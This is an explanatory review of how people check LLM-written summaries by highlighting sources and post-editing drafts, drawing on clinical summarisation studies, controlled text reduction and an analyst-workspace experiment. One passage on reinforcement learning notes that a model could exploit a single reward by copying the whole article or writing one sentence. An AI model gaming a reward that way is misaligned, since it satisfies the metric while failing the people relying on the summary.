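# Human highlighting and editing of machine-written summaries

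## What can go wrong in a summary and how a human check is measured

Highlighting and editing are two ways people check summaries written by large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. A highlight is a mark that a person or program puts on a passage, either in the source to show what matters or in the output to show what is good or bad. Editing here mostly means post-editing, which means correcting a supplied draft instead of writing from scratch. The draft is the model's summary before any person changes it.

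An LLM writes a summary one short piece of text at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt, the source and the words it has already written to compute how probable each possible next piece is, then picks one of the probable ones. This process has to both select what to keep from the source and reword it. The basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the source, although developers can add such a step, so a sentence can read well and still be false.

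### Kinds of error

Take an invented hospital note:

> A 71-year-old woman fell at home on Tuesday and broke her wrist. She takes a blood thinner. A head scan showed no acute bleeding. She should stop the blood thinner until the clinic sees her on Friday. Her daughter, a teacher, drove her in.

And an invented draft:

> A 71-year-old woman, whose daughter is a teacher, broke her wrist when she fell down the stairs. A head scan showed no acute bleeding. The clinic will see her on Friday.

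The fall down the stairs is an unsupported statement. She may well have fallen there, but the source gives no evidence for it. The missing instruction about the blood thinner is an omission, which is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. The daughter's job is misplaced emphasis, since it is true and in the note but takes up space in the opening sentence that should have gone to more important information. Some studies divide unsupported statements further. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, for example, has a separate class for contradictions, where the record and the summary give conflicting information on the same point.

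Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted such errors in summaries of 100 randomly chosen adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. GPT-4 condensed the doctor's note for each visit from about 800 words to about 235. OpenAI released the version used, gpt-4-0613, in June 2023, so the figures describe a model more than three years old. Two emergency-medicine residents compared each summary with its note. They found an inaccuracy in 10% of the summaries, such as a bedside test reported as positive when it was negative. They found a hallucination, which here means a statement with no counterpart in the note, in 42%, and an omission of something clinically relevant in 47%. A third of the summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5.

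The 42% should be discounted somewhat, because in 15 of the 48 hallucinations the model had filled in a gap left by the software that strips identifying details from records, and many others were standard follow-up advice that the doctor had not written down. When Williams and colleagues left these out after the fact, the error-free share was 47%. A senior physician also scored every error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was only 0.57. But the most harmful error, with a score of 6, was one of the filled gaps. The model described vertigo as "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine.

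Hallucination rates look much higher per summary than per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues, who found that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes were hallucinated. If each sentence in a 20-sentence summary carried that risk independently, about 26% of such summaries would contain at least one hallucination.

Newer models still make errors, though the mix varies with the material. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored 51 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3. Unsupported claims scored lowest, at 1.55. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collects comments from ten physicians, who complained more often of missing information than of invented information.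 One invention they reported was the word "severe" for a narrowed heart valve recorded as "moderate" in the chart.

Emphasis is harder to score because people disagree about it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 13 models summarised the same texts at lengths from 200 words down to 10, since the least important facts should drop out first. The researchers compared the facts that remained with the importance ratings of 18 experts. The average correlation was 0.24, where 1 would mean the same ranking, compared with 0.22 for a baseline of randomly chosen text. For example, all three physicians who rated medical trials gave the statistically significant results the top mark of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. But in some fields the experts hardly agreed with one another (the correlation was 0.16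 for astrophysics), so the models are only part of the reason for the low score, and someone who wants a particular emphasis has to ask for it.

### Where a person can act

There are three points at which to do so: before the model writes, after it has written, and in training.

People highlight the source before the model writes the draft, so their highlights affect which facts it includes. Highlighting the blood-thinner sentence would probably have kept it in the draft above and pushed out the daughter's job. It would have done little to change what the draft says about the stairs, because the model still chooses the wording. Highlighting also depends on careful reading, since a fact the reader skips goes unmarked.

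An editor working on the finished draft can in principle fix every error, but some are harder to see than others. The stairs appear in the draft, so she can quickly check them against the source note. The blood thinner is missing from the draft, and she won't notice that unless she reads the note or already knows the patient.

Training a model on people's marks and corrections changes its later drafts but not the current one. It works better for recurring problems, such as opening with family details, than for isolated errors. A model trained on edited summaries also learns from any errors the editors left in.

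Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) studied what users want from such tools in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*. They reviewed 70 papers on assisted writing and found five kinds of human-AI interaction: guiding the model, selecting or rating its outputs, post-editing, interactive editing (where the model rewrites the text in response to each change) and writing with the model's suggestions. They noted that ratings and edited texts can also be used to train the model. They then built a mock-up of each kind of interaction and interviewed 16 people who had some experience of editing or summarising.

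Most of the 16 participants wanted at least to proofread the result and "have the final say". They thought guiding the model would be quick, though one objected that at the end "you're stuck with it". Some expected post-editing to save a good deal of time, while one thought that putting a draft into their own style would be as much work as starting afresh. With interactive editing, people worried that a small change might disrupt sentences they had already fixed. Cheng and colleagues concluded that every tool should let the user edit the final text, whatever else it offers. No model was running in these sessions, since the researchers had written the "AI" text themselves, so the interviews are evidence of participants' preferences but not of how many errors they would have caught.

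### Ratings and edit distance

The simplest way to judge a summary's quality is to ask a qualified reader to score it. Common scores include completeness (how much of the important content is there) and correctness (how well the statements agree with the facts in the source). In a blinded rating, the reader does not know who or what wrote the summary.

An average score can conceal a minority of summaries that should not be used. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues took 292 discharge summaries by physicians at a Dutch hospital and had GPT-4o write a second version of each. Two clinicians rated both versions, in random order and with authorship hidden. The model's versions scored lower on completeness (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5), about the same on correctness and higher on conciseness. The total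 scores were equal, at 14 out of 15, but both clinicians said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care and only 85.3% of the model's.

Blinding also takes some effort. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had to give GPT-4o a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because its uneven use of them might have revealed which summaries it had written. Emergency physicians then rated its one-sentence summaries as more accurate than their colleagues' (4.18 to 3.40 over 99 cases). However, they judged both against the same packet of older notes and could not confirm anything a colleague had learned at the bedside.

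Studies of editing often report something cheaper, the edit distance. As *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) defines it, this is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text so that long and short texts are comparable (*FLAWS* (2025) does the same with words in place of characters):

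share changed = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Deleting "no " from "no acute bleeding" changes 3 of 17 characters, or 18%, and reverses the meaning. In a summary of 1,500 characters, the same deletion changes 0.2% of the text, which would look negligible in a table of results. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a laboratory report, where correcting 273 K to 298 K changes only two characters but may require checking the records.

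Edit distance is still a fair measure of effort. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, asked five clinicians to correct notes on 57 mock consultations. Most of the notes were written by models from the generation before today's LLMs. The edit distance between a note and its corrected version correlated with correction time at 0.78, more strongly than any of the more elaborate measures they tried. Correction time correlated more strongly with omissions (0.78) than with incorrect statements (0.60), which they explain by saying that typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one. A large edit distance therefore tends to mean that the editor added things. A distance of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the draft was flawless or that the editor never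 checked it.

### What a check achieves

What matters for safety is the number of errors left at the end. It depends on the catch rate, which is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer removes, and on the reviewer's own mistakes:

errors left = draft errors × (1 − catch rate) + errors the reviewer adds

A human check reduces the number of errors in a summary only if draft errors × catch rate exceeds the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose a draft has 5 errors, and the reviewer catches 60% of them but introduces 0.5 on average. The checked summary then has 5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5 errors, half as many as the draft. If a better model's drafts have only 0.5 errors each, the same reviewer leaves 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is more than the drafts had. A check may therefore stop being useful when the model improves.

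The formula counts all errors equally, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for each kind of error, or for serious errors alone. It also depends on knowing what the errors were. Moramarco and colleagues' five clinicians agreed only moderately on how many incorrect statements a note contained (0.54 on a scale where 0.67 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement), and they agreed less on omissions (0.37). A catch rate for omissions therefore depends partly on whose idea of a complete note the study used.

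To show that review helps, a study needs three texts for the same source: the untouched draft, the edited draft and one that a person wrote by hand. If these contain 2, 3 and 4 errors respectively, a researcher who compares only the edited draft with the handwritten text will report that person and machine together do better than a person alone, and miss that the person made the machine's draft worse. If they contain 6, 4 and 3 errors, a researcher who compares only the two drafts will find that the review helped, and miss that the person would have done better without the machine. Handwritten texts contain errors too. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, evaluators counted an average of 1.3 incorrect statements in the consulting doctors' notes and 3.9 in the generated ones.

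The pattern in the first set of numbers is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, and there the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The experiments vary widely, and AI agents did most of the reading and extraction with small human audits, so neither number predicts much about a given summarising tool. But the same team had found the same pattern by hand, mostly with older kinds of AI, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). That paper calls a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over both partners "synergy". People who propose human review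 as a safeguard on a model's output are claiming at least that editing improves the draft, but most of the experiments didn't test this.

Edited drafts can disappoint partly because of over-reliance, which means accepting a draft's content because it is there, without checking it. Many writers call this automation bias, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for only one of the habits of mind behind it. The paper treats over-reliance as something a person does and trust as an attitude. A hurried doctor, for example, may distrust a draft and sign it anyway. Comparing edited drafts with texts written from scratch helps expose over-reliance, because a false statement that keeps appearing in the edited drafts and never in the others most likely came from the model and the editor missed it. Some of the people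 Cheng and colleagues interviewed expected themselves and others to over-rely on drafts. One said, "For most people, if presented with something, they're going to go with it."

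## Highlighting a document before the model summarises it

Readers highlight the source document before the model writes a draft, so they can't rely too heavily on the draft when choosing what to highlight. How well highlighting works depends on who highlights, how much they highlight, and whether the model can ignore the highlights. A small trial on hospital notes tested the least strict version, in which the highlights are only a hint.

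### Fifteen discharge notes

For *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (2025), Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues drew 15 notes at random from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The notes came from two intensive care units for heart patients and averaged 320 words. GPT-4o summarised each note twice, once as plain text and once with phrases highlighted in light blue using HTML tags. The team planned to rewrite the summaries later for patients with a sixth-grade reading level, so they prioritised detail over brevity.

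For the plain notes, the prompt was "Give me a short structured summary of this EHR note" (EHR stands for electronic health record). For the highlighted notes, the team added "focusing on the highlighted information" and the code for the blue background. They found this wording by trial and error on a note excluded from the evaluation. Their first attempt, without "short" or "structured", produced a summary longer than the note. They tuned the prompt on plain text before adapting it for highlights, which if anything favoured the plain notes.

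One of the researchers then listed every important item in each note, such as "extubated without incident" (the breathing tube came out without trouble), and checked which items each summary contained. The same researcher also counted false items, redundant or misleading headings, and true facts placed under the wrong heading.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights | Notes on which highlights did better / equally well / worse |
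|---|---|---|---|
| Average completeness | 96% | 88% | 13 / 2 / 0 |
| False items | 2 | 3 | not reported |
| Improper headings | 4 | 30 | 12 / 3 / 0 |
| Misplaced items | 2 | 8 | 5 / 9 / 1 |

(For headings, the article's text gives 11 better and 4 equal, but its note-by-note counts add up to 12 and 3.) Although completeness rose by only eight percentage points, highlighting, or something that came with it, removed two thirds of the omissions. The 15 notes contained 513 important items, of which the summaries of the plain notes left out 62 and those of the highlighted notes 21.

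For example, note 15, about a patient who had an aortic valve replaced, has 128 words and 37 important items. The summary of the plain version included 31 of the items in 91 words. It mentioned "one vessel coronary artery disease" twice and put the patient's narrowed valve under patient information instead of medical history. The summary of the highlighted version included all 37 items in 111 words. Both summaries had about one item for every three words, so the second scored better here because it was longer. Length doesn't explain the overall result, because the two sets of summaries had almost the same total length across all 15 notes.

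Note 15 is also odd because it never describes the operation, which was the main event of the hospital stay. Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues assume the surgeons recorded it elsewhere. The summary still scored 100% because it included everything in the note.

### What the trial leaves open

A program, not a person, highlighted the 15 notes by marking every phrase that matched an entry in a list of heart-related terms. The team had built the list in earlier work, starting from the cardiology branches of SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for clinical records. They collected longer phrases from other discharge notes by joining neighbouring terms and adding the words next to them, then reviewed the candidates partly by hand. They accepted "normal ejection fraction", a finding about how well the heart pumps, and rejected the fragment "step down unit for further". They then trained a neural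 network on the accepted and rejected phrases and used it to judge further ones.

The highlights were dense. The article describes note 15 as rich in information, with some of the stop words (words like "the" and "of") left unmarked. A doctor who highlights a note for a colleague might mark three lines, and the colleague would understand that the rest mattered less. Highlighting nearly everything doesn't show which parts matter most, and it probably worked more like an instruction to be thorough.

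An instruction alone might also have produced the improvement, since only the prompt for the highlighted notes contained one. The study therefore shows only the combined effect of the highlights and the instruction. To separate the two, the team would have had to test the plain notes with a request to keep every clinical detail, and the highlighted notes with the plain prompt. A test with randomly chosen highlights would also have been useful.

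The scoring is also a weakness. The article's first author, a doctoral student in computer science who had helped to develop the highlighting program, scored the summaries under a senior co-author's supervision. The article mentions no blinding and no second scorer, so the student presumably knew which summary was which. This matters more for judgements, such as whether a heading is redundant, than for nearly factual questions, such as whether a summary mentions the breathing tube. The headings produced the most lopsided result.

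The summaries were also only about 22% shorter than the notes, and for one note both versions were longer than the original, whereas GPT-4 cut the notes by about 70% in Williams and colleagues' study of emergency visits. A summary that keeps nearly four fifths of the words has room for almost every fact, so most omissions are oversights that a reminder could prevent. When a summary is 70% shorter, many facts must be left out, and a program that highlights nearly all of them gives no guidance about which to leave out.

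The difference in correctness is meaningless, because the five false items were split 2 to 3, as evenly as five can be. One false item changed an "or" to an "and", which presented two alternative readings of a finding as if both held. Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues calculated that they would need roughly 40,000 items in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably, but their conclusion still lists correctness among the improvements. It would be unsurprising if highlighting had no effect on correctness, since the model still chooses the wording.

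For completeness, on the other hand, the statistics are stronger than the article makes them. It reports a p-value of 0.01 from Fisher's exact test, which suits a comparison of two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and others who did not. Here the same 15 notes appear on both sides. The article also counts the two ties in favour of the plain notes. A sign test fits this design better. It drops the ties and asks how often the remaining 13 notes would all point the same way if highlights made no difference and each result were a coin toss:

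p = 2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002

(The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that all 13 could have favoured the plain notes instead.) The same test gives about 0.0005 for the headings and 0.2 for the misplaced items, so the last difference could easily be luck. A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it would be just as small if the scorer was biased towards the highlighted versions or if the extra words in the prompt had caused the whole difference. These are problems with the trial's design, which a better test can't fix.

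### Making the highlights binding

GPT-4o could use facts outside the blue passages and skip facts inside them. *Controlled Text Reduction* (Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues, 2022) had earlier defined a much stricter task. Given a document with highlighted passages, the model has to write a coherent text that contains "all and only" the highlighted content, plus the minimum needed to connect it. A person or another program chooses the content, and the model supplies the wording. The highlights may be sentence fragments from different parts of the document, so the model has to use the surrounding text to connect them correctly.

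*Don’t Add, don’t Miss* (Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a news article about a drought. A forecaster in the article thinks a heavy hurricane season might soon lessen or end the drought in the Southeast. The model answer, which is supposed to contain only what the highlights cover, reports him as saying that "the drought might end soon". This follows the rule but is broader and more hopeful than his forecast. Cutting a qualification can mislead as much as inventing a fact, so when the rule is binding, whoever placed the highlights takes on some of the model's responsibility for distortions.

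Training a model for this requires documents with highlights and matching summaries, and no large collection of these existed. For their 2022 paper, Slobodkin and colleagues therefore started with news articles that already had human-written summaries. They paid 11 trained workers to find, for each fact in a summary, the shortest passages in the article that stated it, and used those passages as the highlights. The workers marked 488 pairs of articles and summaries, which the team kept for development and testing. On a sample that several workers marked, their highlights overlapped by 82%. An existing program marked the roughly 287,000 training pairs, but less accurately. About a third of what it marked was not in the workers' highlights, and it missed about a third of what the workers had highlighted.

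Here, too, the highlights record what earlier summary writers thought generally important, not what a reader marked in a new document for their own purpose. Slobodkin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real users can mark whatever interests them.

Their first model wrote fluently and was clearly influenced by the highlights, but it left out more than half of the highlighted facts. Raters gave its texts 4.58 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.12 when the model saw the highlights without the rest of the article and 2.76 for the highlights strung together. In a fact-by-fact check of ten articles, the output contained 46% of the highlighted facts, and 52% of the facts in the output came from the highlights. For a version of the model that saw no highlights, the figures were 27% and 30%.

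In the same check, the whole article supported 85% of the facts in the texts written with highlights and 81% of those in the texts written without, a small difference for ten articles. A third of the unsupported facts arose because the model wrongly joined separate highlights. Each half of such a statement may be true even though the link between them is invented, so a person who checks the highlights one by one against the summary could easily miss the error.

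### How later training improved adherence

A year later, Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues made three changes, starting with the training examples. About 30% of the automatically placed highlights in these examples did not match the summary. A model trained on such examples learns to skip some highlights and add facts from outside them. The researchers had GPT-4 write new summaries for the same highlighted articles by listing the highlights, merging them into sentences, and then producing the final text. They then trained Flan-T5, a much smaller model, on these summaries.

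They also used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They alternated between two rewards, one for the share of the highlighted wording that appeared in the output and one for the share of the output's wording that appeared in the highlights. Either reward would be easy to exploit alone, because a model can cover every highlight by copying the whole article, and it can avoid all unmarked content by writing a single sentence that uses only highlighted wording.

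The last change affected how the model picks each next word while it writes:

score = log(probability of the text so far) + λ × overlap of the completed text with the highlights

For each candidate word, the model drafts the rest of the summary, and the program measures how well the result matches the highlights. The number λ sets how much weight this match gets relative to the model's own score for the word. Drafting an ending for every candidate is slow, which may rule the method out for everyday products, according to the paper.

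The researchers again checked ten articles by hand. A larger version of the 2022 model covered 73% of the highlighted facts, and 66% of its output came from the highlights. Flan-T5 trained on GPT-4's examples reached 91% coverage and 79% adherence. Adding the rewards gave the best coverage, at 93%, and adding the look-ahead gave the best adherence, at 86%. Using both gave results in between. In the original paper, which used its own sample of ten, a smaller version of the 2022 model scored only 46% and 52%. These percentages are therefore rough, but the improvement from GPT-4's examples is large enough to believe.

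GPT-4, with two worked examples in its prompt, matched the wording of the highlights less closely than the small models trained on its texts (75 on a scale of word overlap, against 80 to 86), though it may only have reworded more. Even in the output of the model that kept to the highlights best, about one fact in seven had not been highlighted, so a person still had to make sure the text kept to them. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) extends the task to several documents at once, so that a user can choose passages from all of them for the model to merge into one text.

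### What SummHelper's users did

In *SUMMHELPER*, Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues (2023) put the 2023 model into a tool and watched people use it. SummHelper first suggests highlights, which are the 30% of sentences that a small program ranks as most important. The user accepts or rejects them and can highlight anything else. The model then writes a summary from the final selection and shows it beside the source. When the user points at a sentence in the summary, the matching source passages turn bold, so the user can compare the two and correct the summary.

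Six people whom the researchers already knew tried the tool on two news articles, playing an intern journalist. They gave it an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They rated how well the summaries covered their highlights at 4.7 out of 5, and the suggested highlights at 3.7. Most of them found the suggestions more useful for the longer article.

A second study is more informative about oversight. Six other acquaintances summarised one article with SummHelper and another with a stripped-down version, which produced an ordinary automatic summary for them to edit. With SummHelper, all six weighed each suggested highlight carefully and often kept only part of it. With the stripped-down version, four of the six skimmed the article and accepted the summary with minimal changes, although their instructions said that "meticulous attention to detail is mandatory". They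 took 7.0 minutes on average, compared with 11.1 for SummHelper.

This is a clear case of over-reliance, and choosing highlights seems to have counteracted it. The likely reason is that people have to read passages to select them, so by the time a draft appears they already know what it should contain and can notice omissions. But the two versions differed in more than the highlighting. The stripped-down one used another model and lacked the bold links to the source, which participants especially valued. The researchers also knew the participants, watched them work and had built the tool being tested. With highlighting, participants took four minutes longer and were more careful and confident, but nobody rated the finished summaries, so it is unknown whether they contained fewer errors.

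### Highlights that the model chooses

The model may also be able to highlight the document itself. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, using a method called HIGEN. The model first picks 30 key sentences from a long document. In a new session, it then receives the document, its list and an instruction to focus only on those points. The method requires no further training. The researchers ran three open models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters, on 300 US government reports and 272 queries about meeting transcripts.

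Two automatic measures of accuracy gave different results. SummaC estimates how well the source's sentences support the summary's. On the government reports, it rose by 12 to 18 points, for example from 48 to 66 with Qwen3-8B. FActScore splits the summary into single claims and has another LLM check each one. On the same reports, it rose by almost 5 points for one model and by 1 for another, and fell slightly for the third. On the meetings, SummaC barely changed, while FActScore rose by 3 to 5 points. The method probably improves accuracy, but it is hard to say by how much, and Du and colleagues report no human ratings of accuracy to check the two measures against.

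They also tried lists of sentences from LexRank, a 2004 program that uses no LLM and picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. On the government reports, these lists alone produced between 60% and 90% of the improvement in SummaC. Much of that benefit must therefore come from having a list of source sentences, regardless of how they were picked. The FActScore results again differ. Scores with LexRank's lists were lower than with a plain prompt, which suggests that the model picked better sentences than LexRank did.

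Unlike passages marked by hand on a page, a model's highlights may not be the author's own words, which is a drawback for anyone checking the summary. HIGEN's models sometimes reworded or merged sentences for their lists, which can introduce errors. Models can also select exact passages, which helps with checking. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects short source passages before it writes and cites them in the summary, which cut the time people needed for fact-checking by almost half.

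The general improvements in this line of work don't depend on a person, since a list of medical terms was enough to reduce omissions in the discharge notes and a model's own list improved its accuracy scores on long reports. A person can still add her own view of what matters, which a model may not share. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that a model makes nearly the same choices each time it summarises (a correlation of 0.98 between runs), so a fact it ranks low will probably be left out however often one asks. When GPT-4o rated the importance of topics directly, its ratings were closer to those of experts than its summaries were (0.53 against 0.25), which is a reason to have a model choose what to include before it writes. But its ratings matched its own summaries only moderately (0.50), so asking a model to rate importance is not a dependable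 way to learn what it will include.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that people still prefer human-written summaries to those of newer models. It compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. In blinded ratings, people preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairings. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. Because people wrote the whole summary, the study doesn't show whether their highlights would give a model the same advantage. Du and colleagues did not compare their models' highlights with a person's.

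For a general summary of a government report, a person's highlights may add little to what the model would pick. They should matter more when a user wants information that most readers don't, though she can sometimes ask for it faster with a sentence in the prompt. Highlighting takes longer, but it makes her read the source, which people in SummHelper's small trial skipped when they already had a finished draft.

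## Highlights, notes and groupings as guidance for a report on 40 documents

A reader working through many documents can highlight passages, set irrelevant documents aside, sort the rest into named groups and attach notes, often on a large screen or a digital whiteboard. *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (Tang, Krokos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM writes a better report when it receives such a workspace along with the documents. The team, mostly at Virginia Tech, called the method space-steered summarisation.

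### A case with a known solution

The documents came from *The Sign of the Crescent*, a fictional case for training intelligence analysts. It consists of 40 short reports from 2003, of which 23 are relevant. In one, a man in Queens tells a carpet seller that he will pick up the carpet he ordered. According to another, there is C-4 explosive in the seller's shop. Together the documents point to three simultaneous bomb attacks under one coordinator, on the New York Stock Exchange, on Boston harbour and on a train to Atlanta. No single document describes the plot, so writing a good report requires inferring it.

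The team laid out the case in Miro, an online whiteboard, working backwards from the solution. They grouped the relevant documents as in the solution and named each group. They highlighted the names of the key participants, attached notes identifying the coordinator, and joined the relevant documents in a timeline. They then converted all this from Miro into structured text. For example, a group became a name followed by the full text of its documents, and a note became a sentence tied to a document's number. They prompted GPT-4o to act as an FBI agent and predict the threat, giving the main finding first and then a section on each part of the plot.

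The prompt had eleven versions, each with a different selection of these marks. GPT-4o wrote ten reports from each version, at ten temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The answer key had 33 points: 12 for the people involved, 5 for the date and time, 6 for the three targets, 5 for recognising a coordinated attack, 3 for the explosives and 2 for naming no wrong locations. GPT-4o also graded the reports by answering a list of questions about each one and then scoring its own answers.

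| What GPT-4o received | Average score | Who | When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 documents | 34.4% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 56% |
| All documents + connections | 44.4% | 28% | 69% | 28% | 61% |
| Relevant documents only | 45.5% | 38% | 19% | 47% | 67% |
| All documents + highlights | 46.4% | 51% | 27% | 27% | 62% |
| All documents + notes | 48.8% | 35% | 92% | 32% | 54% |
| Relevant documents in groups | 65.2% | 60% | 77% | 53% | 73% |
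| Groups + connections | 62.6% | 60% | 72% | 52% | 68% |
| Groups + highlights | 68.9% | 75% | 70% | 47% | 75% |
| Groups + notes | 69.1% | 70% | 88% | 47% | 72% |
| Named groups | 75.9% | 72% | 19% | 100% | 95% |
| Named groups + highlights + notes | 84.2% | 92% | 24% | 100% | 96% |

### Which kinds of guidance helped

Judging by the averages, selecting and organising documents helps far more than marking words. Removing the 17 irrelevant documents added 11 percentage points and grouping the rest added another 20, while highlights on top of the groups added less than 4. Tang and colleagues conclude roughly the same.

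It holds for grouping the documents but not for only selecting the relevant ones. GPT-4o did about as well with all 40 documents and some highlighted names as it did with only the relevant documents, though its scores with highlights varied more, from 27% to 58%. The highlights probably also helped it identify the relevant documents, since those contain the key names. That would explain why highlights added 12 points on their own but little once someone had removed the irrelevant documents and grouped the rest.

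The team also highlighted only names, which are the answers to the "who" questions. With highlights alone, the total score rose by 4.0 points out of 33, and 3.7 of those came from the "who" questions, where the score rose from 20% to 51%. So the model got little from the highlights besides the names. The team didn't test highlighting dates, places or whole sentences.

Group names had a similar effect, raising the "where" score from 53% to 100%. One group was called "NYSE", for the New York Stock Exchange, which is one of the three targets. A real analyst could only write that label after working out the target, so she would already have solved part of the case herself.

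Plain grouping is more interesting because it doesn't include any answers. It shows which documents belong together, but the model still has to work out why. All four sub-scores rose when the team grouped the relevant documents, but nearly half the gain came from the "when" questions, whose scores vary so much (from 19% to 92%) that they deserve little trust. Without them, the averages are about 36% for the documents alone, 50% for either the relevant documents or the highlights, 63% for groups and 86% for named groups. The order stays the same, but grouping adds 13 points instead of 20, and naming the groups adds more than grouping the documents does.

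A high average can also hide poor "when" scores. According to the solution, the attacks will take place on 30 April at 9 a.m. A sample report that Tang and colleagues print in full names the right targets and most of the right people, but it gives no hour and dates the attacks to 29 April, the day for which three of the plotters have booked their train. In the best condition, the "when" score was 24%, so at most four of the ten reports can have earned full marks for the date. The paper doesn't explain why the score fell so far when the groups had names.

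Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. One point on the answer key is worth 3 percentage points, and each average comes from ten reports about a single case. Adding connections to groups appears to lower the score by less than one point on the key, which is too little to conclude that connections do harm.

### Why grouping might help

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* gives some idea of what models missed in the same case without a person's help. In it, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), also at Virginia Tech, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models, which summarised the reports well but seldom drew the connections between them. For example, the models described the container ship bound for Boston without suggesting that its cargo might be dangerous.

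The team then built a system that reads the reports one at a time and joins related ones into a tree. They measured how well it separated relevant from irrelevant reports with the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen reports that are relevant with the share of relevant reports chosen. The system scored 0.81. Yousuf and colleagues count 25 relevant reports out of 41, so on the usual definition a program that called every report relevant would score 0.76. These models were therefore weak at separating relevant from irrelevant reports, which Tang's team had done for GPT-4o in advance.

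Highlights probably helped with the discharge notes mainly by preventing oversights, but in the intelligence case the model also has to link reports that belong to the same plot. Some of these links require outside knowledge. For example, one report mentions Amtrak's train number 19 and later ones use the word "Crescent", which is the name of that train. An analyst who knows this can put it in a note, and a model with a search engine could look it up.

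### The comparison with people

In an earlier study, eight people wrote reports on the same case. Their reports averaged 19 out of 33 points (58%) and ranged from 11 to 29. GPT-4o's best report, written with named groups, highlights and notes, scored 29.5, and its worst in that condition scored 24.5. The model took about ten seconds, and the people took about an hour.

The comparison is unfair, as Tang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The eight people had to find the relevant reports, the plots and the coordinator themselves, while GPT-4o received all of these from someone who had read the solution. Given only the documents, GPT-4o averaged 11.4 points, barely more than the weakest of the eight people. The ten seconds also leave out the time an analyst would need to build the workspace, when most of the thinking happens.

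The grading also differed. The team replaced five points that had required a grader's judgement with fixed criteria, and they report no human check of GPT-4o's grades. If GPT-4o was equally lenient or strict with every report, the order of the conditions would still be correct, but a comparison with people's scores would not be valid.

### From ideal guidance to a real analyst's

Because the workspace came from the answer key, the 84.2% is roughly the most that this kind of guidance could add for GPT-4o. It shows that the model uses correct guidance well. A real analyst will sometimes discard a relevant report, and then the model cannot use the facts in it. She may also put a report in the wrong group, which may lead the model to write a confident account of a plot that doesn't exist.

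To measure the benefit, researchers would need analysts who don't know the solution to build workspaces. They would then compare the model's reports from those workspaces with its reports from the documents alone and with reports the analysts wrote themselves.

*Space to Think as a Common Ground for Human-AI Sensemaking*, a short workshop abstract by North, Harden and colleagues from the same group, reports that "human-generated" workspaces raised an LLM's correctness from 11.0 to 19.5 out of 30 and its quality score from 34.2 to 49.0 out of 60. But the abstract doesn't name the model or the documents, or say who made the workspaces and whether they knew the answer. The 2024 paper also calls its workspace "human-generated", although the team built that one from the solution.

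### Revising a report by changing the workspace

The group's next studies addressed the problem that an analyst keeps changing her workspace as she learns more, and has to check the whole report again if the model writes a new one after each change. *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that revises only the affected parts of the report. An ordinary program lists what has changed in the workspace. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, then infers what the analyst wanted and plans a revision, and a second call to the same model carries it out.

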